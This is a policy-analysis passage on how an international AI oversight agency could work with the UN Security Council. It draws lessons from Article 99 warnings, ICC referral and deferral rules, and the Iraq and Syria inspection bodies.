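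| 1961 | French attack on Bizerte, Tunisia | The Council, already meeting at Tunisia's request, called for a ceasefire |
| 1971 | Fighting and flight in East Pakistan | The Council did not meet until India and Pakistan were at war, over four months later |
| 1974 | Coup in Cyprus | The Council met the same day but adopted no resolution until Turkey invaded |
| 1976 | Civil war in Lebanon | The Council held no formal meeting on Lebanon that year |
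| 1979 | American hostages in Tehran | The Council met in two days and soon called for their release; Iran held them until 1981 |
| 1980 | War between Iran and Iraq | The Council called for an end to the fighting, which lasted until 1988 |
| 1989 | Shelling of Beirut | The Council met the same day and appealed for a ceasefire; Arab mediators brokered a peace accord that autumn |
| 2023 | War in Gaza | The Council met in two days, and the United States vetoed a ceasefire resolution |

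The Council has usually met quickly when the Secretary-General asked it to, but the permanent members have determined the outcome. In 1960 the United States and the Soviet Union both voted to help the Congo, and The National (2023) credits Secretary-General Dag Hammarskjöld's initiative with helping to make a force of 20,000 possible. In 1979 the Council sent Secretary-General Kurt Waldheim to work for the release of the hostages in Iran, but ETV Bharat recounts that Iran rejected his proposals and he returned without securing their release.

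António Guterres invoked Article 99 over Gaza on 6 December 2023. Just Security predicted that his letter would "merely trigger" another meeting, but it had some effect, since the United Arab Emirates circulated its draft ceasefire resolution only after the Council received the letter. On 8 December, thirteen members voted for the resolution, the United Kingdom abstained and the United States vetoed it. The General Assembly demanded a ceasefire the following week.

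Article 99 is most useful for raising a danger the Council has overlooked, so Gaza was a poor test of it. By December 2023 the Council had already voted on seven drafts about the war. Inspectors at an AI agency might learn of a stolen model or a hidden data centre before most governments did, and the agency could then alert the Council to a danger it didn't know about.

Secretaries-General have been wary of invoking Article 99. In 1976 Kurt Waldheim wrote to the Council about Lebanon without citing it, and The New York Times suggested that he wanted to avoid forcing a meeting that Arab governments opposed. Kofi Annan said he had never found it necessary to use the article. By his time, a phone call to the Council's president was often enough to arrange a briefing. Sievers and Daws note that a Secretary-General who invokes Article 99 without result can look ineffectual, and that one who invokes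 it for Gaza but not for Sudan risks being accused of a double standard.

### What officials can do without a vote

The Secretary-General can also investigate, but only the suspected use of chemical or biological weapons. In 1984 Javier Pérez de Cuéllar sent specialists to Iran to look into Iraqi gas attacks, without a mandate from the Council or the General Assembly. They found mustard gas and the nerve agent tabun. The Assembly made such investigations a standing mechanism in 1987, and the Council endorsed it a year later. Any UN member can report a suspected use to the Secretary-General, who decides whether to send a team. He has lists of experts and laboratories that governments have offered, but no permanent inspectors.

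No permanent member can veto such an investigation, but the country concerned can keep the team out. In March 2013, Syria itself asked for an inquiry into an attack at Khan al-Assal, near Aleppo. Other governments reported further attacks, and Syria and the UN disagreed over which sites the inspectors could visit, so the team did not reach Damascus until 18 August. The Ghouta attack happened three days later, a short drive away. The team reported in September that rockets had carried sarin, but its mandate did not allow it to say who had fired them.

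The mechanism covers only the use of weapons, so it could not have replaced the commission that Russia wanted in 2022 to investigate laboratories in Ukraine. The General Assembly could pass a resolution creating a similar mechanism for AI incidents. Investigators would still need a government's permission to enter a data centre, and they would probably need a company's help to understand what they found.

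Agency heads have a weaker power, but when the Council invites them to speak, they can propose principles as well as report. In May 2023 Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's Director General, presented five principles for protecting the Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant in Ukraine, which Russian forces had occupied. The Council adopted no resolution, but IAEA staff at the plant began reporting publicly on whether the principles were being followed.

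UN officials can also tell the Council about a problem before the agency's governing board refers it. On 10 July 2026, Rosemary DiCarlo, the UN's political affairs chief, told the Council of a "lost continuity of knowledge" about Iran's nuclear programme since the United States and Israel began attacking Iran in late February (Global Issues, *Security Council LIVE*, 2026). The IAEA Board reported Iran to the Council two months later.

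The Director-General of the World Health Organization (WHO) has a stronger personal power, though it does not involve the Security Council. Under the International Health Regulations, he can declare a public health emergency of international concern. He must consult the affected country and a committee of outside experts, but the decision is his. In July 2022 Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus declared an emergency over mpox although nine committee members opposed it and six supported it.

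Governments tolerate this power partly because declaring an emergency does not involve accusing anyone of breaking a treaty, and the recommendations that follow are not binding. The power also does not guarantee speed. In January 2020, after his experts divided over the new coronavirus, Tedros waited a week before declaring an emergency.

### How members refuse to listen

On 19 March 2018 Zeid Ra'ad al-Hussein, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, was due to brief the Council on Syria. Russia objected and asked for a vote on whether to hold the meeting. The United Nations' *Procedural Vote Blocks Holding of Security Council Meeting* records eight votes in favour, four against and three abstentions. Russia, China, Bolivia and Kazakhstan voted against, and three African members abstained. The agenda needed nine votes, so the meeting ended after fourteen minutes. The Council had not rejected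 its agenda in this way since 1962.

Russia and China argued that human rights belonged to other UN bodies. Governments could make the same argument about AI, because the General Assembly has already set up a scientific panel and a regular dialogue on it. The Stimson Center, an American research institute, reports that UN members disagree about whether the Council should have any role in governing AI. The head of an AI agency would therefore be safer asking to speak about a particular threat to peace than about AI in general.

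Western members used the same tactic on 5 October 2020. Russia, which held the Council's presidency, had invited José Bustani, the OPCW's first Director-General, to speak about chemical weapons in Syria. The United Kingdom, speaking for six members, objected that he had left the organisation in 2002 and was not relevant to the discussion. The United Nations' *Despite COVID-19, Efforts to Verify Destruction of Syria’s Chemical Weapons Stockpile Continue* records three votes for hearing him, six against and six abstentions.

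The wording of the question may have decided the result. Security Council Report's *November 2020 Monthly Forecast* (2020) says that Russia wanted to ask who opposed the briefing, while the United Kingdom wanted to ask who supported it. The Council used the United Kingdom's wording, so Bustani's supporters needed six more votes to let him in. Under Russia's wording, the six opponents would have needed three more votes to keep him out. The Council could help an AI agency by issuing a standing invitation to its head, which would then take nine votes to withdraw. A treaty outside the UN could not require the Council to do this.

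An official whom the Council refuses to hear can still make his views known. Zeid delivered his criticism at an informal meeting soon afterwards, according to The Wire's *Human Rights Chief Slams Security Council for Inaction on Syria*. Russia's ambassador read Bustani's statement aloud, which put it on the Council's official record. An agency head in this position therefore needs only one member willing to read out a warning. The Secretary-General could also read it out, because Rule 22 lets him make a statement on any question the Council is considering.

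These votes are unusual. Sievers and Daws (2025), in *Patterns of Security Council procedural votes since 2000*, count 32 procedural votes of all kinds at formal meetings. Members normally agree on the speakers beforehand, so they probably drop some unwelcome briefers without a vote.

### Bustani's removal

Bustani said in his undelivered speech, published as *Ex-OPCW chief José Bustani's statement to the UN Security Council*, that he had lost his post after a "US-orchestrated campaign". The OPCW's members had re-elected him unanimously in 2000 for a term lasting until 2005. Early in 2002 the United States accused him of mismanagement and asked him to resign. It failed to win a no-confidence vote in the Executive Council that March, so it called a special session of the Conference. On 22 April the Conference dismissed him by 48 votes to 7, with 43 abstentions.

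Bustani said the real reason was his effort to bring Iraq into the Chemical Weapons Convention. If Iraq had joined, OPCW inspectors might have gone there while Washington was preparing the case for war. The American government, which paid more than a fifth of the OPCW's budget, denied this. Many delegates feared that the organisation would not survive without American money.

In July 2003 the administrative tribunal of the International Labour Organization, which hears staff disputes for many international bodies, ruled Bustani's dismissal unlawful. It held that an agency's head cannot be independent if member states can end his term at will. It awarded Bustani damages, but by then his successor had been in office for a year.

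Bustani's dismissal shows that a government can remove an agency head during a fixed term if it pays enough of the budget and most other members stay neutral. Abstentions did not count, so 48 votes were enough in an organisation of about 145 members. If dismissal had required two thirds of all members, the motion would have failed by almost 50 votes. Bustani had not gone to the Security Council, so his case does not prove that officials lose their posts for doing so.

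The first two Secretaries-General suffered for using Article 99. After Trygve Lie backed the defence of South Korea in 1950, the Soviet Union vetoed his reappointment. When the General Assembly extended his term anyway, Soviet officials refused to deal with him, and he announced his resignation in 1952. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev demanded Hammarskjöld's resignation over the Congo operation and proposed replacing the post of Secretary-General with a committee of three. Agency heads can also face personal threats. After Israel and the United States bombed Iran in June 2025, the Iranian newspaper Kayhan called for Grossi's execution, although he had only reported to his own Board.

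### A right of access for the head of an AI agency

Proposals for AI emergencies already include officials with powers of this kind. In *The World Is Not Prepared for an AI Emergency*, Truby models his proposal partly on the WHO's power to declare an emergency. He wants governments to agree on triggers and a severity scale, and to name a global coordinator within the UN system who can convene them quickly. He would let the coordinator act when AI is only one of several plausible causes, because proof might come too late or never. In a second article, *We Need a Plan for When Superintelligent AI Breaks Loose*, he argues for a single authorised channel for communication and containment.

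Other proposals rely on existing institutions. The Center on International Cooperation recommends recurring AI briefings to the Council, because the permanent members do not agree enough to create a new body for AI. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock* (2026) proposes back channels between governments, modelled on Cold War hotlines. It also suggests that the UN's digital technology office write protocols for cross-border AI incidents, which officials could activate without waiting for states to agree.

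None of these proposals gives a single official the right to take an accusation to the Security Council. The best argument for such a right is that a divided governing board can delay reporting urgent information. The case of Iran supports this only weakly, since the Council already knew a great deal about Iran's programme while the Board delayed its report. The right would matter more if the agency discovered something secret and the offender's allies on the board wanted to delay reporting it.

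An official can also choose not to refer a case, as ElBaradei probably would have done over Iran in 2005 if the decision had been his. An official's personal power of referral should therefore supplement the board's power rather than replace it.

False alarms are a serious danger, particularly if the official is allowed to act on suspicion, as Truby recommends. An outage that looks like an attack by an AI system might be an ordinary software fault. After one or two such mistakes, governments could dismiss a correct warning, and they might show inspectors less for fear of a sudden accusation.

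A short list of triggers would reduce this risk. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) developed eight criteria for deciding when an AI incident needs an international response, and tried them on ten incidents. They would escalate three kinds of event before any harm is confirmed: AI assistance with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make it work), and a developer's loss of control over its system. They took the idea from the WHO's rules, which require states to report even a single case of diseases such as smallpox.

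Gomez and colleagues also found that constant alarms can become meaningless. Some harms, such as psychological damage to a small share of a chatbot's users, are continuous and worldwide, so they would meet the tests for international spread every day. They propose reacting to an abnormal change in the harm's rate, severity or distribution. Few harms of this kind would belong before the Security Council anyway.

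A fixed list will also miss cases. Using the eight criteria, the researchers escalated five incidents, issued milder alerts for two and discarded three, including an alleged plot to use the poison ricin. Another discarded incident involved military targeting. Existing AI rules often exclude military targeting, but that exclusion would make little sense for the Security Council, which is responsible for international peace and security. The sample is small and the researchers were testing their own criteria, but the missed cases suggest that an agency head needs some discretion beyond the list.

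Requiring the agency's head to report a threat would protect the head better than making the report optional. If the treaty says that the head "shall" report a theft of model weights within a day, a powerful government has less reason to lobby against the report or punish the head for making it. Governments could still put pressure on the head over discretionary warnings, so the treaty should give the head a single fixed term and allow dismissal only for proven misconduct and by a vote of two thirds of all members. The treaty should also limit the head's warning to what happened and how certain the staff are, and leave the governing board to decide whether a state has broken the agreement.

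The treaty could let the agency's head send a warning to the board, the Secretary-General and all fifteen Council members at the same time, even if he had no right to speak in the Council. The Secretary-General could then invoke Article 99, or any Council member could request a meeting under Rule 2, though the others could still vote down the agenda. If a dangerous model were spreading between data centres, even a same-day meeting might be too late, so the head should first telephone the governments and companies able to shut the machines down.

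## Requests from the Council to the agency: the Rome Statute's two-way links

The Security Council may want something from an AI agency, such as an inspection in a country that never joined the agency's treaty, just as the agency's head may need the Council's attention. The most developed rules for such requests are in the Rome Statute of 1998, which founded the International Criminal Court (ICC) to try individuals for genocide, crimes against humanity, war crimes and aggression. The Statute allows the Council to start or halt an investigation, and allows the court to report governments that refuse to help it.

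### What the Statute and the agreement provide

The ICC can normally act only if the crime took place in a member state, the suspect is a citizen of one, or a non-member has accepted the court's jurisdiction by declaration. Article 13(b) of the *Rome Statute of the International Criminal Court* removes these conditions when the Council, acting under Chapter VII, refers a "situation" to the prosecutor. The Council chooses the country and the period, while the prosecutor and judges decide whom to charge. China, Russia and the United States have not joined the court, yet they can vote to refer situations in other countries and veto any referral of situations in their own.

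The Council can also request a pause under Article 16, again by a Chapter VII resolution. The court may then not begin or continue the investigation or prosecution for twelve months, and the Council can renew the request any number of times. A 1994 draft of the Statute would have barred the court from prosecuting any case arising from a situation the Council was handling under Chapter VII, unless the Council gave permission. One permanent member could therefore have kept the court out by vetoing permission. Under Article 16, the court can proceed unless the Council votes to stop it, and a permanent member that wants the case to continue can veto the pause.

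Article 15 bis applies similar logic to the crime of aggression when a member state or the prosecutor starts the case. The prosecutor must first check whether the Council has found that an act of aggression occurred. If six months pass without such a finding, the prosecutor can go ahead with the permission of the court's judges, unless the Council has requested a pause. A permanent member therefore cannot protect an aggressor just by blocking a finding.

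Under Article 87, the judges may make a formal finding if a member state ignores a request, such as one to arrest a suspect. They may refer the finding to the Assembly of States Parties, where all the court's members sit, or to the Council if the Council sent the case. They may also report a non-member that has broken a specific agreement to cooperate. Under Article 115, the court's money comes from its members' contributions and from the UN, "in particular" for cases the Council refers. The General Assembly must approve any UN money.

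The court and the UN signed their relationship agreement on 4 October 2004 (Assembly of States Parties, *Negotiated Relationship Agreement between the International Criminal Court and the United Nations*). Article 17 obliges the Secretary-General to send the prosecutor any referral immediately, with relevant documents, and to pass on any request for a pause. When the court reports a refusal to cooperate, the Council must tell it what action, "if any", it has taken, but no provision obliges the Council to act. The agreement also uses "if any" for the court's response to a pause request, but the court has little freedom there because Article 16 of the Rome Statute already forbids it to proceed.

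### Three votes on referral

The Council referred Darfur, in western Sudan, to the court on 31 March 2005. The vote was 11 to 0, with Algeria, Brazil, China and the United States abstaining (UN 2005). The American delegate said her government would have preferred a hybrid tribunal in Africa. The United States also objected in principle to the court trying citizens of countries that had not joined it.

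The UN Security Council's *Resolution 1593 (2005)* contained two concessions to that view. If a country outside the court, other than Sudan, sent personnel to Sudan on an operation authorised by the UN or the African Union, only that country could try them. It also left the whole cost of the referral to the court's members and voluntary contributors, rather than the UN.

Lawyers disagree about whether the exemption is valid. Opinio Juris' *Can the Security Council Implicitly Amend the Rome Statute?* (2013) sets out an exchange between Kevin Jon Heller and Jennifer Trahan. Heller argued that the Council must refer a whole situation or nothing. Trahan thought the Council could exempt people, but conceded that the court's prosecutors and judges might well side with Heller. An AI agency could face the same problem if the Council asked it to inspect every data centre in a country except those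 owned by a permanent member's companies.

On 26 February 2011, while Muammar Gaddafi's forces were attacking protesters, the Council, including China, Russia and the United States, voted unanimously to refer Libya to the court on the same two conditions. The court issued its first warrants only four months later, as the Nuremberg Academy notes, but rebels killed Gaddafi that October before anyone could arrest him.

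In May 2014 France proposed a referral of Syria, with the support of more than sixty governments. The draft covered crimes by all sides in the civil war and repeated the concessions on immunity and money. Thirteen members voted for it, but Russia and China vetoed it. The concessions were written for the United States and offered Russia nothing it wanted, since Russia was protecting the Syrian government. Libya had also turned Russia against such referrals. In May 2026 its delegate still complained to the Council that the court had "helped legitimize the destruction of Libyan statehood", according to the UN.

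### How the Council used the pause

The Council invoked Article 16 before it had referred any situation. In June 2002 the United States vetoed an extension of the UN mission in Bosnia because it wanted its personnel protected from the court. Two weeks later the Council asked the court not to proceed for twelve months against personnel serving in UN operations from states that had not joined the court. It renewed the request in 2003. The United States stopped seeking another renewal in 2004, when photographs of American soldiers abusing prisoners at Abu Ghraib had made it hard to get enough votes.

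There was no case to pause in either year. The Council had used a power meant for pausing particular investigations, for example during peace talks, to give a whole class of people immunity in advance. Later requests to pause actual cases failed. The African Union repeatedly sought a deferral for Sudan's president, Omar al-Bashir, but the Council never granted it. In 2013 a draft resolution to defer the cases against Kenya's president and deputy president received seven of the nine votes it needed, with eight abstentions.

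### Refusals the Council did not answer

The court wanted Bashir for war crimes, crimes against humanity and genocide, but he kept travelling abroad. The Assembly of States Parties' *Non-cooperation* lists eleven decisions about Darfur between May 2010 and November 2015, some against Sudan and others about countries that had received him, including Chad, Kenya, Malawi and the Democratic Republic of the Congo. In June 2016 the prosecutor, Fatou Bensouda, told the Council that its failure to respond had encouraged governments to invite and host him. She asked "how many more such findings must be rendered" before the Council acted. The judges added findings against Djibouti and Uganda the next month.

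Some of these governments would probably have received Bashir anyway, because the African Union had told its members in 2009 not to help arrest him. But the Council never tested whether pressure would change their minds, and governments could see from earlier cases that a finding had no consequences.

The Council had also made refusal easier when it wrote the referral. Resolution 1593 obliged Sudan and the other parties to the conflict to cooperate but only urged everyone else to do so. The court's members had a duty under the Statute to arrest Bashir, but a non-member could receive him without defying the Council. Akande and de Souza Dias (2019) argue in *Cooperation with the ICC* that the Council should act decisively when it refers a situation. That is sound advice, since the Council is seldom more united than when it agrees to refer. But the United States, which abstained in 2005, might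 have vetoed a resolution that required all UN members to cooperate.

In December 2017 the ICC prosecutor argued that the Council's power to refer a case brings a "corresponding duty" to make states arrest the suspects. That duty is hard to find in the law. Article 13(b) does not mention it, and the Statute could not impose it on the Council even if it did.

By then the judges were becoming less willing to report refusals. In July 2017 they found that South Africa should have arrested Bashir during a visit in 2015, but they declined to refer the matter, partly because earlier referrals had achieved nothing. In 2019 the appeals judges upheld a finding against Jordan but cancelled its referral. The judges were free to do this because Article 87 makes referral optional. A report can still have some uses if it is ignored, but a court that expects no answer may stop sending reports.

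In January 2025 Italian authorities arrested Osama Elmasry Njeem, accused of running prisons in Tripoli where guards tortured and killed detainees. Two days later they sent him home to Libya instead of surrendering him to the International Criminal Court. A year later, the court's judges referred Italy's breach to the Assembly of States Parties rather than the Council. According to the University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *The International Criminal Court confirms that Italy should respond*, Judge Motoc dissented, arguing that any referral should go to the Council, which had referred the Libyan situation to the court.

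Her objection fits the wording of Article 87, but the Assembly was the more promising choice. It has a procedure for such cases. Courtroom Mail's *Referral by the Presidency of the International Criminal Court of Italy's non-compliance* records that the Assembly's Bureau used this procedure to invite an Italian representative to a meeting on 1 April 2026. The full Assembly is due to take up the matter at its session starting on 7 December. The Assembly of States Parties' *Report of the Bureau on non-cooperation* (2025) again asks member governments to try to get the Council to address the court's communications.

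The prosecutor's office still briefs the Council regularly on Darfur and Libya, but appearing in person depends on the host country. In May 2026 the Deputy Prosecutor, Nazhat Shameem Khan, told the Council she was briefing it on Libya by video because the United States had not issued her a visa. An AI agency's relationship agreement should therefore provide for video briefings, particularly if its inspectors might accuse an American company.

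### Who paid

The court's members paid for the Darfur and Libya investigations through their ordinary contributions, while China, Russia and the United States owed nothing because they are not members. Contrario ICL's *A Critical Review of Security Council Resolution 1593 (2005) on Darfur* (2013) argues that this arrangement contradicts Article 115, under which the UN should pay for the Council's referrals.

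The article names the UN as a source of funds but makes any payment subject to the General Assembly's approval, and the 2004 agreement leaves the conditions to "separate arrangements". The court therefore had no right to UN money, and the objection reads too much into the article. The stronger objection is that the Council had no authority to rule out UN money, because Article 17 of the Charter gives the General Assembly control of the budget.

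So the Council gained the power to start and stop the court's work without giving the court money or help with arrests in return.

### The case for referral anyway

The court could not have prosecuted crimes in Darfur without the Council's referral. Sudan had not joined the court, and Bashir's government was not going to accept its jurisdiction over the government's own crimes. In October 2025 the judges convicted Ali Kushayb, a leader of the Janjaweed militia, of murder, rape and other crimes committed in Darfur in 2003 and 2004, and later sentenced him to twenty years in prison. Sudan has never handed over Bashir, whom the army overthrew in 2019, but Kushayb's victims would have had no trial in The Hague if the Council had waited for better terms.

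The 2011 Libya referral has produced results even more slowly. German authorities arrested Khaled El Hishri in 2025, and the court heard evidence in May 2026 on seventeen counts concerning Mitiga Prison in Tripoli. allAfrica's *Libye* (2026) reports that his trial will be the first since the referral. Eight public warrants were still outstanding in 2025.

Libya also shows that a referral is not always the only route to the court's jurisdiction. In 2025 the Libyan government made a declaration accepting jurisdiction over crimes from 2011 to the end of 2027, according to the University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *International Criminal Court*. Gaddafi would not have signed such a declaration in 2011. When Njeem challenged the court's jurisdiction, three judges rejected his argument on 2 November 2026, two relying on the Council's resolution and Judge Flores Liera on Libya's declaration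 (ICC, 2026).

The judges were divided over how long a referral lasts, though they accept that it can cover later crimes "sufficiently linked" to the crisis the Council referred. Opinio Juris' *Libya’s Acceptance of the International Criminal Court’s Jurisdiction* (2025) describes an earlier dispute over a militia that controlled the town of Tarhuna from 2015 to 2020. The majority found a link to the events of February 2011, but Flores Liera did not. The Council could have avoided the question by giving the referral an end date, though an early one would have excluded both Njeem and El Hishri.

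On balance, the referrals were worth having even on poor terms. A mandate alone was of some use to the court, because people wanted for crimes eventually travel or lose their protectors.

### The same links for an AI agency

An AI agency would get much less from a bare mandate than the Court does. Its job would be to verify what states do, and a data centre, unlike a suspect, will not travel to a country that cooperates. If the government that controls the site keeps inspectors out, they can learn only what satellites, chip sales and informants reveal. Delay would also matter more, because a conviction twenty years after a massacre still has value, whereas an inspection even one year late may find a forbidden model already trained and copied.

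The treaty should still allow the agency to inspect a non-member at the Council's request, as inspectors have done under the Council's own mandates. Without such a provision, members could object that the agency was spending their money on work outside its treaty. The Council's resolution would have to require the state to admit the inspectors.

The resolution would also have to state what the inspectors are checking. Murder and rape were already crimes in Darfur before the Council acted, but a country that has not joined an AI agreement breaks no rule by training a very large model. The Council could order that country to stay below the agreement's limit on computation, or ask the agency just to report what it finds. If the request gives inspectors no right of entry or no clear question, the agency's governing board should be free to decline it.

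A power to pause inspections is much more dangerous. A twelve-month pause would be long enough to finish a forbidden training run and hide the results, and other members might start their own runs once they could no longer check their rivals. Even if the treaty left this power out, the Council could use Chapter VII to order UN members to suspend inspections. But the permanent members may demand such a clause as a condition of joining, and then it should at least be narrow. Each pause could require a Chapter VII resolution naming one site and one reason, and expire after thirty days. That would rule out a blanket exemption like the one the Council gave in 2002.

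Evidence should remain protected during any pause. Articles 18 and 19 of the Rome Statute let the prosecutor ask the judges for permission to preserve evidence while the rest of an investigation is suspended, but Article 16 has no such exception. Under an AI treaty, seals and cameras should stay in place and chip usage should still be recorded, even if inspectors may not enter.

The agency should report every refusal of access to both the Council and its own members within a few days. The court's judges choose whether to report and to whom, and they have become reluctant to do so. The agency would also have a stronger reason to report, because the state refusing entry would usually be the one under suspicion, while many of the court's complaints were about third countries that let a suspect pass through. In the resolution requesting an inspection, the Council could commit itself to meet within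 days of a refusal and require all UN members to help, including those that supplied the chips or host the suspect company's cloud services. The commitment to meet would not guarantee a second vote, but other states would have to help even without one.

Article 18 of the court's agreement with the UN also lets the UN give the prosecutor documents in confidence, "solely for the purpose of generating new evidence". An AI agency could accept intelligence about a hidden data centre on the same terms. But relying too heavily on such material is dangerous. In 2008 judges suspended the court's first trial, of the Congolese militia leader Thomas Lubanga, because the prosecutor had collected documents that might have helped the defence but had promised their suppliers, including the UN, not to disclose them. The agency should therefore refuse to make any promise that would stop it from telling an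 accused state about evidence in its favour.

Inspections requested by the Council also need money before they start. The treaty could let the governing board postpone a request until someone has agreed to pay. A small emergency reserve would prevent a permanent member from delaying urgent inspections by withholding funds. Article 116 of the Rome Statute lets the court take voluntary contributions from governments, individuals and corporations. An AI agency should not accept money from corporations, since an AI company would have an interest in paying for inspections of its competitors.

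## Verification bodies created by the Council itself

The Security Council can also send its own inspectors, because Article 29 of the Charter lets it create subsidiary bodies. These bodies need no referral clause, since the Council writes their mandates and receives their reports. The Council created two in succession to disarm Iraq, and a third, run jointly with the OPCW, to find out who was using chemical weapons in Syria. Each lost its access or mandate once the permanent members disagreed about the country concerned.

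### UNSCOM in Iraq, 1991 to 1999

The Council created the first body, the United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM), five weeks after the Gulf War. *United Nations Security Council Resolution 687* (1991), adopted under Chapter VII, required Iraq to give up its chemical and biological weapons and all ballistic missiles with a range of more than 150 kilometres. UNSCOM would inspect the sites Iraq declared and others it chose itself, and supervise the destruction of the weapons. The formal ceasefire depended on Iraq's consent, which Iraq gave three days later as a defeated country. The ban on Iraq's exports would last until the Council agreed that it had finished disarming, so any permanent member could use its veto to keep the ban in place.

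Iraq and the UN set out the inspectors' rights in an exchange of letters that May. According to UNSCOM's *United Nations Special Commission*, inspectors could enter any site above or below ground without notice, interview people, copy records, take aerial photographs and send samples abroad. SIPRI, a Swedish peace research institute, called this the most intrusive verification regime ever devised.

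Iraq often resisted when inspectors used these rights. UNMOVIC's *Compendium of Iraq's Proscribed Weapons Programmes* (2007) recounts that in the first year, Iraqis fired shots to stop a nuclear team from photographing lorries and held another team in a car park for four days. Iraq also destroyed many weapons secretly, which later made it almost impossible to prove that they were gone. It revealed the scope of its biological programme only after Hussein Kamel, the head of its military industries, fled to Jordan in August 1995.

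UNSCOM reported to the Council in writing every six months and gave extra briefings when needed. By March 1998 it had supervised the destruction of 48 long-range missiles, 38,537 filled and empty chemical munitions and 690 tonnes of chemical agent, according to UNSCOM (1998). It had also destroyed Al-Hakam, Iraq's main biological weapons plant.

UNSCOM was always short of money. UN members could not agree to pay for it through their regular contributions, so the Council made Iraq liable for the costs, to be paid from oil sales. Iraq refused to sell oil on the UN's terms until 1996, so the commission relied on frozen Iraqi assets and donations. In October 1996 its chairman warned that he would have to start closing the operation in January. The commission survived because Iraq began exporting oil that December, and 0.8 per cent of the proceeds went to the inspectors.

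Governments also lent UNSCOM most of its experts and paid their salaries. Iraq accused the inspectors of spying, and in early 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the inspections to eavesdrop on the Iraqi military. The inspectors' own review, UNMOVIC's *Observations and Lessons Learned*, acknowledges a "strong perception" that the United States had compromised the commission's independence. Iraq had stopped cooperating in October 1998. UNSCOM's chairman withdrew the inspectors on 16 December, just before American and British air strikes began, and they never went back.

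### UNMOVIC, 1999 to 2007

The Council took a year to agree on a replacement. Resolution 1284, reprinted in the Arms Control Association's *UN Resolution 1284*, passed on 17 December 1999 by 11 votes to none, with China, France, Russia and Malaysia abstaining. The resolution created the United Nations Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC), again under Chapter VII, and gave it "immediate, unconditional and unrestricted access" to sites, records and officials.

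UNMOVIC replaced UNSCOM, and its rules addressed the complaints about the earlier commission. UNMOVIC's inspectors were UN employees, and governments could give it intelligence but received none in return. UNSCOM had sometimes relied on one national laboratory to analyse a sample and had not shared samples with Iraq, so UNMOVIC was required to use at least two laboratories and reserve a portion for Iraq.

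UNMOVIC reported every three months. The Council offered to suspend sanctions if Iraq cooperated. An adverse report would have ended the suspension on the fifth working day afterwards unless the Council decided otherwise. The Council never granted the suspension, so this rule was never applied. The Washington Institute, an American research organisation, complained in 2000 that the emphasis had moved from controlling Iraq to supervising UNMOVIC's chairman.

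Iraq kept UNMOVIC out for almost three years and admitted it only in November 2002, when the Council was briefly united and American forces were gathering nearby. In the next 111 days the inspectors carried out 731 inspections at 411 sites, as Findlay records in the Arms Control Association's *The UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission*. Iraq did not deny them access to any site, but it obstructed private interviews with scientists and left at least 100 questions unanswered. The inspectors found missiles that exceeded the permitted range and began destroying them, but found no hidden stockpile of chemical or biological weapons.

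The inspectors left Iraq in March 2003 because the United States and the United Kingdom were about to invade. Two permanent members had thus ended the inspections without needing a Council vote, while the inspectors were getting results. The American-led team that searched Iraq afterwards, with far more time, did not overturn the inspectors' conclusions.

UNMOVIC lasted four more years, working from New York, where it studied satellite images. Its mandate had no expiry date, so the Council needed a new resolution to abolish it. The United States wanted to close it, while France and Russia favoured keeping its expertise in some form. Findlay proposed turning it into a permanent UN inspectorate for weapons of mass destruction. The Council closed it in June 2007, by 14 votes with Russia abstaining, according to UN News' *Iraq*. Russia objected that UNMOVIC had never certified that the Iraqi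 file should be closed (United Nations, 2007).

### The joint investigation in Syria, 2015 to 2017

In 2015, OPCW inspectors could establish that someone had used chemical weapons in Syria, but their mandate did not let them say who. On 7 August, the Council unanimously created the Joint Investigative Mechanism of the UN and the OPCW to identify those responsible. The resolution's text, in the United Nations' *Security Council Unanimously Adopts Resolution 2235 (2015)* (2015), does not invoke Chapter VII. The Council relied instead on the duty to cooperate that it had imposed on Syria in Resolution 2118.

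The investigators' right of access was narrower than in Iraq. They could demand to see places, people and materials only where they had "reasonable grounds to believe" that access was justified, including in areas outside the government's control. They sent the Council a progress report every 30 days and had to complete their first full report within 90 days of starting full operations. Their mandate ran for one year, and the Council renewed it once.

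Russia stopped supporting the investigators because of their findings against the Syrian government. On 24 October 2017 it vetoed a second renewal of their mandate, which had 11 votes in favour, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Renew Mandate of Joint Investigative Mechanism*. Two days later the investigators blamed the government for the Khan Shaykhun attack as well. They had not visited the town because they considered it too dangerous, and Russia used this to attack their report. Edmond Mulet, who led the investigation, told the Council that the evidence was sufficient, credible and reliable, according to UN News' *Both ISIL and Syrian Government responsible for use of chemical weapons* (2017).

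Sanders-Zakre (2017), in *Russian Vetoes End Syria CW Probe*, reports that Russia wanted substantial changes to the investigators' methods, not simply closure, and that a draft it backed received only four votes on 16 November. Russia vetoed an American draft the same day. On 17 November it vetoed even a 30-day extension that Japan had proposed and twelve members supported, and the mandate expired at midnight.

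The OPCW's own investigation team started work in June 2019, nineteen months after the joint investigation closed, and took up cases that the earlier investigation had left unresolved. According to the OPCW (2026), the team establishes facts but cannot make a final finding of non-compliance. It issued its fifth report in January 2026.

### Resolution 1540 and a committee without inspectors

The Council has also imposed rules on all UN members at once. In Resolution 1540, adopted unanimously under Chapter VII on 28 April 2004, it required them to pass and enforce laws that keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and the materials for them, away from terrorists and other non-state groups. The Council adopted the resolution about seven months after President Bush proposed it. Chatham House's *Terrorism and Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2004) observes that the Council can make law this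 way much faster than states can negotiate a treaty.

The UN Security Council's *Resolution 1540* (2004) provided for only weak supervision. It set up a committee of all fifteen Council members and required each state to report to it within six months on the steps it had taken or intended to take. The committee can consult experts but has no right to inspect anything, so it depends largely on what governments choose to tell it. Two years later, 62 states had not sent a first report. The committee has outlived all three investigating bodies, probably partly because it threatens nobody, and its current mandate runs to 2032.

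A similar resolution on AI could oblige every state to license large data centres and punish the theft of model weights. It could bind countries that might otherwise attract companies trying to avoid the treaty. But many governments resented the Council legislating for the whole world in 2004, and they would resent it more if the permanent members with the largest AI industries wrote the rules. The resolution would also need an agency to check whether states were applying the laws they reported.

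### The two foundations compared

| Point | Body created by the Council | Treaty agency |
|---|---|---|
| Consent and membership | The Council can bind any UN member without its consent | Binds only states that join |
| Reach over non-parties | Any country the Council names | None, unless the country agrees or the Council orders it to cooperate |
| Speed | Weeks or months once the Council agrees | Usually years |
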